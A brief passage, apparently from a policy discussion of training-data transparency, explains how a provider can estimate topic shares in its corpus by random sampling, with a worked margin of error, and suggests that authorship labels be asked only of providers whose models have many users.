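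A provider can estimate each subject's share of the training data from a random sample, without classifying billions of documents. A sample of 100,000 documents would put a category that makes up 1% of the data between about 0.94% and 1.06%. Labels showing who wrote a text take more work because the provider has to search the whole corpus, so it would be reasonable to ask for them only from providers whose models have many users.
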